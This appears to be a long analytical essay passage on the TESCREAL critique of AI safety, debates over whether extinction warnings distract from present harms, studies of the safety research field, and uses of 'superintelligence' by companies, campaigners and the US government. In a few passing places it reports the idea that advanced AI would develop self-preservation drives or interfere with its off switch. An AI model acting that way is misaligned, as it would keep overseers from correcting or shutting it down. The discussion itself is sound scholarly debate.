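TESCREAL began as an abbreviation. At *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, an online Truthdig event in July 2023, Torres recalled that they had found it unmanageable to list every ideology after each person's name. Torres has since used the term as the name of a single thing. In a later reference article, *TESCREAL*, Torres writes of a "movement" that dates from the early 1990s and of "TESCREALism", which they say became very influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. Calling the ideologies a movement takes more evidence than listing them together, because it implies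 that the members want something in common and not only that the ideologies are connected.

The argument has four steps:

1. The seven groups share people, texts and money.
2. They descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and the eugenicists' prejudices survive in them.
3. People from these groups founded and paid for the leading AGI companies, so their ideologies drive the race to build AGI.
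4. By presenting AGI as a safety problem, the companies can pose as humanity's protectors while they release unsafe products and avoid accountability.

The first step is the best supported. Torres's main example is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and expected a singularity. He also helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The early emails fit this account, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom both tried out their ideas on the Extropians' list.

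The second step depends on what counts as eugenics. Torres distinguishes two waves. Supporters of the first tried to change who had children, so that the traits they valued would become more common over many generations. Supporters of the second hope to alter people directly with genetic engineering and other technologies, which could work within one lifetime. Transhumanists reply that the first wave relied on coercion, while they want free choice. Torres answers that a "liberal" eugenics would in practice become illiberal.

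The literature on superintelligence offers some support for this. Vinge counted biological improvement of the brain among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos. Jaiswal also reports that Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by key figures and point to support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they consider racist. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a reply from inside the movement, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics but admits a race and gender imbalance among longtermists.

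The descent is less clear for effective altruism. *Against TESCREALISM*, a hostile blog post, traces it to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, none of whom it regards as a eugenicist. Torres would dispute that description of Singer, because he co-wrote a book in the 1980s that defended ending the lives of some severely disabled babies. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023) ties the movement more closely to transhumanism.

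A genealogy also depends on where the historian starts. Wang traces the fear of dominant machines to Norbert Wiener and cybernetics, a more respectable origin than eugenics. But lukeprog left Wiener out of his 2012 list of predecessors, so it is easier to show that Wiener's ideas resemble the community's than that the community got its ideas from him.

For the third step, Gebru points to DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg she places in the bundle, and to early money from Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. She adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it from Bankman-Fried. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google but thinks it is only part of the explanation. Belief and profit probably mattered at different times. Belief helps explain why anybody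 set up a company to build AGI when there was no product to sell, but it is much less necessary as an explanation now that the products sell.

OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team is a fair example of the fourth step, since one of its leaders left complaining that the company had put products first. Gebru prefers the example of Musk, who signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and announced a new AI company the same year. But the language of safety doesn't always serve the companies, since MIRI uses it to ask governments to stop them.

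### Whether origins discredit the concern

A reader could accept all of this history and still ask whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, a question that critics of Gebru and Torres accuse them of skipping. Two works make the link to eugenics part of their criticism. In *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids". *Whose Safety?* (2026), which draws on both *First Monday* studies, cites the community's ties to eugenics as a reason AI safety makes anti-Blackness harder to address.

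*Against TESCREALISM* calls this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its source instead of the reasons for it. It compares this to an opponent of democracy inventing the category "Demotism" to group democracy with fascism and communism, then condemning all three for the deaths that fascism and communism caused. The post argues that this method can discredit anything, because any target can be grouped with something worse. It adds that one intellectual ancestor who favoured eugenics does not make all the descendants eugenicists.

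Gebru and Torres give a partial answer in their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, where they say that the discriminatory attitudes of past eugenicists remain in the movement to build AGI. Evidence about people in the movement today can support this claim. If true, it would be a good reason not to let those people decide what an ideal future looks like. But it would not show that a machine designed to maximise a score will leave its off switch alone, because the calculation that it would interfere with the switch does not depend on race, intelligence tests or the person who first worked it out.

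The origins of a belief matter when someone has to take it on trust. Most people cannot assess the technical arguments, so they rely on the fact that many experts are worried. If those experts learned the worry from the same few books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Ahmed and colleagues' study supports this point more than the history of eugenics does, though the point applies only to experts who learned the worry from those sources.

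*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' historical method to the critics themselves. It traces their talk of secular religion and promised paradise to theological and ideological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this history is correct, it doesn't refute the critics, for the same reason that their history doesn't refute Bostrom.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offers a way to keep what is useful in the criticism, using a distinction from political philosophy. A concept is general and widely shared, and a conception is one detailed interpretation of it. Nearly everyone values justice, for example, but people disagree about what it requires. On this view, Gebru and Torres object to one conception of AI safety, in which AGI has a special and desirable place in human history. Someone can reject that conception without rejecting the concept of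 AI safety, as Gebru and Torres do when they ask researchers to build limited systems that put people's safety first.

### Differences inside the bundle and worry outside it

In the most careful reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the label explains something. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would notice their shared belief in elections before their disagreements.

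Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI but reject transhumanism. *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both settling space and creating digital minds.

Torres had said at the Truthdig event that "accelerationists" and "doomers" hope for the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. This reasonably describes Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but not Tomasik. It also understates the difference, because people who want the same future will still disagree about whether to build AGI if only some of them expect it to kill everybody. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views.

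People who came to the worry from outside are the hardest for their account to explain. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped to invent modern AI, and Gebru agreed at the event that neither had belonged to the bundle. She attributed their concern to personal contact. Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. She also wondered whether some scientists want to feel important. Torres recalled that members of the community had once struggled to interest either man in superintelligence.

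Contact may well explain how Hinton and Bengio heard the arguments, but not whether they had good reasons to be persuaded. Gebru's explanation works only for someone who already thinks the reasons are bad. Torres recalls that the two men resisted the same message for years, which counts slightly against her explanation because they were not easily swayed. Stuart Russell does not fit the pattern either, since he had a career in ordinary AI research and proposed a technical problem in standard technical terms.

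Another dispute is whether the concern depends on longtermism. In Torres's account, the reasoning is that the universe could hold so many future people (10⁵⁸ by one estimate) that the poorest 1.3 billion people alive now hardly count by comparison. Gebru recalled hearing a version of this argument more than ten years earlier from someone just back from an effective altruism conference. In that version, even a minute chance that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity outweighed everything else.

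The case for research on AI risk depends on counting future people only if the risk is very small. About 8 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected loss is 80 million lives, which would justify a great deal of research even if no one else were ever born. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is 8 lives, and the problem looks more urgent than malaria only if future people are counted. Yudkowsky's similar calculation in 2001 counted only the living.

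Brennan says that hardly anyone in the community relies on the one-in-a-billion version, because people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement with Torres is factual, and that whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years. That is right about people who think the probability is large. It is less convincing for anyone who puts the risk at one in 100,000, where the expected loss is 80,000 lives and the ranking of AI against other causes still depends on how much future people matter.

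Brennan also notes that the two sides sometimes want the same policy. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which would stop many of the projects Yudkowsky wants to stop.

### AGI as a research goal

Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of their history, that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose because the purpose determines what it should and should not do. Gebru and Torres take this as a reason not to build the general system, whereas MIRI used a similar observation about military systems in 2014 to argue for more research on highly reliable AI.

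Their conclusion is too strong if it means testing is useless. Developers can check whether a general system helps with a particular crime or makes a particular mistake, and each check rules something out. But they can never finish testing, because users will always think of a task that nobody tried.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) criticises the same goal on scientific grounds. It argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify what they work on. It recommends that they state specific engineering and social goals, pursue several worthwhile goals by several methods instead of ranking everything by its distance from AGI, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing goals. A team trying to detect a disease earlier can ask doctors and patients whether it has succeeded, whereas one trying to build AGI must first choose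 among rival definitions, which settles in advance what will count as progress.

The objections to the TESCREAL study don't affect this argument, because it doesn't depend on the intellectual ancestry of AGI's advocates. It is also compatible with very different hopes for AI. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to drop AGI, but in favour of a goal close to superintelligence. However, the argument is advice to a research community, and the companies that run the largest AGI projects may ignore it.

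Critics also object to how companies talk about AGI. *The AGI Mythology*, by the research group AI Now Institute, describes a "veneer of inevitability" in the argument that if one company does not build AGI, another will. The report says this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) also finds AGI presented as inevitable in two essays about the future of AI, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman begins the story of AI with the melting of sand to make computer chips, which makes AGI look like the natural result of thousands of years of discovery and obscures the decisions of particular firms and investors.

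A close reading like this shows how an essay works but not whether it convinced anyone. The device is also much older than the companies, and earlier writers used it with nothing to sell. Butler thought in 1863 that only the date of the machines' rule was in doubt, and Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any attempt to stop. The companies' critics are closer to MIRI than to Vinge on this point, because MIRI's campaign for an international halt makes sense only if people can still choose not to build the machine.

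## Counts of papers, surveys of experts and survey experiments

### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics mostly write papers with people from their own side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this using 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They selected and sorted the papers in three steps:

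1. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept papers that matched at least one.
2. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and rejected papers whose main topic was neither AI safety nor AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers.
3. They calculated what share of each paper's matches came from the safety list. A paper with only safety words counted as pure safety, one with only ethics words as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed.

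The two sides were almost equal, with 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way across all their papers, then drew a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same side, compared with about 50% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to side.

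The sorting rule matters a great deal because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed on their own side. For every 100 links between the sides, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stayed within a side. This leaves no room for a third group, so the calculation must either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. If it omits them, the 83.1% describes only people who never used the other side's keywords, and it is not surprising that people on opposite sides seldom worked together.

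The choice of keywords also affects the results. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on telling customers why a bank's software refused them a loan could count as either. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model was much better at deciding which papers to keep, and its decisions matched those of two human judges in 91% and 94% of cases. But the keywords alone determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics. "Existential risk" is on the safety list and "superintelligence" is on neither, so the study cannot show how many safety researchers worry about superintelligence.

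Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. (The abstract mistakenly says 5% of papers.) However, the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because prolific authors connect almost everybody in a co-author network, whatever they write about.

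Distances in the network show a similar pattern. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, so the two groups are further apart than chance would predict. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are no further from safety researchers than from each other. This fits a scattered field better than two closed camps.

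### How much of the research concerns extinction

Most peer-reviewed research on making AI safe is about ordinary machine learning. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023 for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, running or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, 383 remained.

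Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, for example when wrongly labelled training data make a program less accurate. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes the papers on existential risk and superintelligence, but also work on corrigibility and on machines that change their own code. They give no separate figure for existential risk.

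Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are wrong to associate AI safety mainly with existential risk. Their review supports this for journals and conferences, but the search rule affects the result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a paper could enter the review without mentioning "AI safety", while a paper on Bostrom's "control problem" might use none of the three required words. They also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who worry about superintelligence publish much of their work.

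### How often the words appear

The number of safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences has risen more than a hundredfold since 2019, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but its 2026 figures include only ICLR and ICML.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
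| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The largest category of papers is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, followed by training for alignment. Developers want both for ordinary products, so the rise in papers does not measure concern about superintelligence.

Other counts give very different totals because they define the field differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks research on new technologies. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* describes AI safety as a small part of AI research in both the United States and China. Yet ETO's *AI safety* credits Carnegie Mellon University alone with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, more than the 585 that all three conferences accepted in those years by the other count. ETO uses a broad definition and covers many more publications.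 Its latest figures, announced in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, stop at 2024.

These are counts of topics rather than words. There seems to be no good data series on how often "superintelligence" appears in papers or in the news, and the available figures are mostly tallies on aggregator websites. A count of "alignment" would have to exclude biology papers about aligning DNA sequences. A count of "Super Intelligence" in American government documents from September 2026 onward would include many references to ordinary software.

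*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news reports from six countries and finds that the socioeconomic and environmental risks of AI get the most coverage, though the pattern varies between countries. Extinction is therefore not the main AI risk that newspapers report.

### What AI experts have heard of

Many people who work on machine learning do not know the vocabulary of superintelligence research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, which received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. Field asked how familiar they were with each of several concepts, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

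| Concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised tool in ordinary machine learning, which 41% had at most heard of.

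Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, a claim close to one Omohundro made in 2008.

Field found that people who knew the terms were more worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The link is weak, since the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, which means one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field also attended, and they were likely both to know the terms and to be worried.

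In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read an extract from Russell's 2014 essay, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. None of the passages clearly changed their opinions. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics simply have not heard the arguments, but the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage.

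The answers about risk also depend on the wording. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. When the survey was taken, before much of the recent progress in AI, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. That figure may well be lower now.

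### The "distraction" criticism

Some critics say that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from the damage AI already causes. They made this argument prominently in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, among which they listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

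Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that hypothetical risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". A *Nature* editorial, quoted in the institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial said this image also lets company executives dominate the debate. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of using terms such as "existential risk" to misdirect regulators.

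The criticism can be right even if extinction is a real possibility, because officials have limited time and foundations have limited money. Discussing a machine that does not exist costs a company little, whereas a law about its current data or workers could reduce its profits. People harmed by current systems, such as someone arrested because of a faulty face match, often have little influence over what officials discuss.

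### Testing the criticism on readers

Headlines about extinction do not seem to make people less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 from Britain and 1,500 from the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

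Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about extinction. Other groups saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

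The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Effects in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The earlier result for capability is from the first experiment, and the earlier results for likelihood and impact are from the second.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | **+0.25** |
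| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | -0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first experiment they also made people think it was more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of a distraction effect. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

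*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the result that the distraction claim is untrue, which is too strong. Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. A rating scale also lets someone give every harm a high score, but a parliament that spends a day on one bill cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, gives a better reading, which is that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

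Some campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction does not move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that it has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They work at advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they have a practical interest in finding effective messages. Their conclusion does, however, fit the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave to present harms.

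### Funding and legislation

The claims about institutions are harder to test, because nobody can randomly assign governments to hear about extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the criticism into four supposed effects and reply to each:

- **More investment and hype.** Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply.
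- **Executives who dominate the debate.** They already had money and power, as tobacco and energy executives did in earlier debates about regulation.
- **Companies that talk mainly about the future.** There is little evidence that they do this consistently, and Google publicly apologised for current faults in its image generator.
- **Politicians who neglect current harms.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

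These replies show that the critics have not proved their case, but the case could still be true. Politicians who passed laws on deepfakes might have passed more if they had heard less about extinction. The reply about Google is also weak, since a company may have to respond to a public embarrassment and still prefer to talk about the future. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for example if work on removing bias from training data does nothing to reduce existential risk. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

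They rely partly on *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn’t Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), which looked for signs of distraction in the months after the letter. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk, but gives evidence on both sides.

In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $0.57 million over five years. Gebru's research institute also received a new grant in August 2023. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have planned these before extinction became a popular subject. Even so, the grants make it unlikely that funding for AI ethics collapsed immediately.

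Grunewald estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches about other AI topics. More interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright but more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and most other effects were close to zero. The method assumes that no unmeasured event influenced both kinds of search, but a big news story about AI could easily do so. Grunewald calls the evidence weak.

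President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Bletchley Park summit the following month supports the critics more, because three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects connected with existential risk. Grunewald replies that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. The British government said existing international and national processes were the best way to deal with present harms.

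Britain later dropped bias, but not loss of control, from the work of its renamed AI Security Institute, which makes that assurance less convincing. The critics had feared this kind of outcome, but a government focused on crime and national security might have dropped bias even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

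## "Superintelligence" in company names, campaigns and government orders

### From a threat to a product

Companies that critics accuse of dwelling on extinction also use "superintelligence" to describe what they hope to build and sell. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI, to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

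Between those dates, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which they used the word for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the world's largest companies. They suggested that the leading developers agree on how fast AI should improve, and that an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants should inspect any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. Projects below that level would be exempt from such regulation, so the proposal needed a line between superintelligence and ordinary AI.

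They gave two reasons for building it at all: they expected a much better world, and they thought stopping would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it falls every year and more people are trying. Stopping everyone, they wrote, might take something like global surveillance. This fits badly with their own proposal, in which they hoped inspectors could enforce a limit by tracking computing power and energy use to find large projects. Inspectors could enforce a ban the same way.

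Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the next month he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their announcement promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but did not define superintelligence. They planned to improve the machine's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to sell nothing in the meantime so that commercial pressure would not interfere. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in the "trust and safety" teams that remove abusive posts from websites. By November 2025 he had become more willing to release systems gradually. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, he accepted a description of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do any job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all. Under this definition, a superintelligence could start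 work knowing less than the people around it, which Bostrom's definition does not allow.

In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and appointed Alexandr Wang, the founder of a company that prepares training data, as chief AI officer. A month later Zuckerberg told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". In his public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he said Meta would use it to give everyone an assistant that knows them well and helps with their own goals, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts.

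"Personal" describes who directs the machine and has no bearing on whether it will follow directions. Zuckerberg's plan therefore can't work as advertised until someone solves the control problem. The plan also increases the risk from malicious owners, because a billion people with a superintelligence each would include many who want to hurt somebody. A single central system avoids that problem but gives enormous power to whoever runs it, which was Zuckerberg's objection. His letter acknowledges new safety concerns and says Meta must be careful about which systems it releases for anyone to copy.

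Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta's superintelligence division, has recently been much blunter, warning against handing society over to AI, Giella reports. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team. Nine days earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman defined "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It would usually specialise in one kind of problem and would be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", without a high degree of independence. One of his examples was medical superintelligence. Microsoft had already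 tested a diagnostic system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, against about 20% for a group of doctors who had to work without books or colleagues.

Such a system is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition because, like a chess program, it is superhuman in only one field. The narrowness is deliberate and makes the system easier to test, which is why Gebru and Torres also prefer limited systems. Suleyman also promised an AI companion for everyone who wants one. A companion has to handle whatever its user brings up, so his argument from specialisation applies much better to the medical system than to the companion.

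### What campaigners want to prohibit

Opponents adopted the companies' word because it named what they wanted to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose preamble describes the companies' goal as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The number of signatories later passed 100,000.

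The 2025 statement sets no period, whereas the institute's pause letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months, and it puts the burden of proof on developers. Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second would keep the ban in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it was safe.

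The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The results show little enthusiasm for a race, but they are weaker evidence of support for a ban, because people who haven't heard what enforcement would involve can easily agree that a machine should be safe.

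Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Its definition is hard to use in a law because, if the signatories are right about superintelligence, it may be too late to act by the time a test shows that a machine outperforms everyone. A workable law therefore has to prohibit something that comes earlier and is easier to measure, such as training above a certain amount of computing power, and any such substitute will also prohibit some harmless systems. These problems count against using the statement as a draft law, but as a goal for legislation it is no vaguer than a call to prevent nuclear war.

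Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write such a law in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason attacked the list in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Even if the list does cover today's AI, that doesn't show that the drafters made a mistake. A list of precursors that no existing system met would give no protection against the next one, and people who want a pause want it to affect today's most advanced projects. The criticism is stronger if the list also covers ordinary products that don't need to be banned to prevent superintelligence.

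In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This would prohibit the process in I. J. Good's argument rather than the superintelligence it would lead to. The drafters would not have to measure general intelligence, but they would have to say how much help from AI is too much, since engineers already use AI to write the software that trains its successors. Congress has passed neither ban. Giella reports that in early December Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

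### How the federal government adopted the term

President Trump renamed all AI "super intelligence" in the same month that Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. He had been looking for a new name for some days, amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs. *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he polled his followers several times on Truth Social, the social network he owns, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. *'Artificial' or 'super'?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that "supreme" was another candidate.

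Trump announced his choice at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". All United States documents would switch to "the much more accurate term", he said, and he hoped the world's would too. In the same speech he compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to climate change, which he considers a hoax, and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". Walker points out that the word already referred to intelligence beyond human abilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant it in that sense. The White House did not immediately answer when Axios asked.

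Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day, according to Wiley Rein. He argued that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could constrain innovation. Three years earlier, Altman and his colleagues had used "superintelligence" to argue for such a body.

In another poll after the speech, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The poll is poor evidence of what the public wanted, because the president had already publicly picked one of the two names and voters could not choose to keep "artificial".

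Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. Its main provisions are these:

- **The new name.** Departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not laws, as far as the law permits.
- **The old name.** The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in any setting where the order applies.
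- **Exemptions.** Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.
- **The definition.** Super Intelligence means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence.
- **The next step.** Within 60 days Kratsios must send the president a proposed legal definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI.

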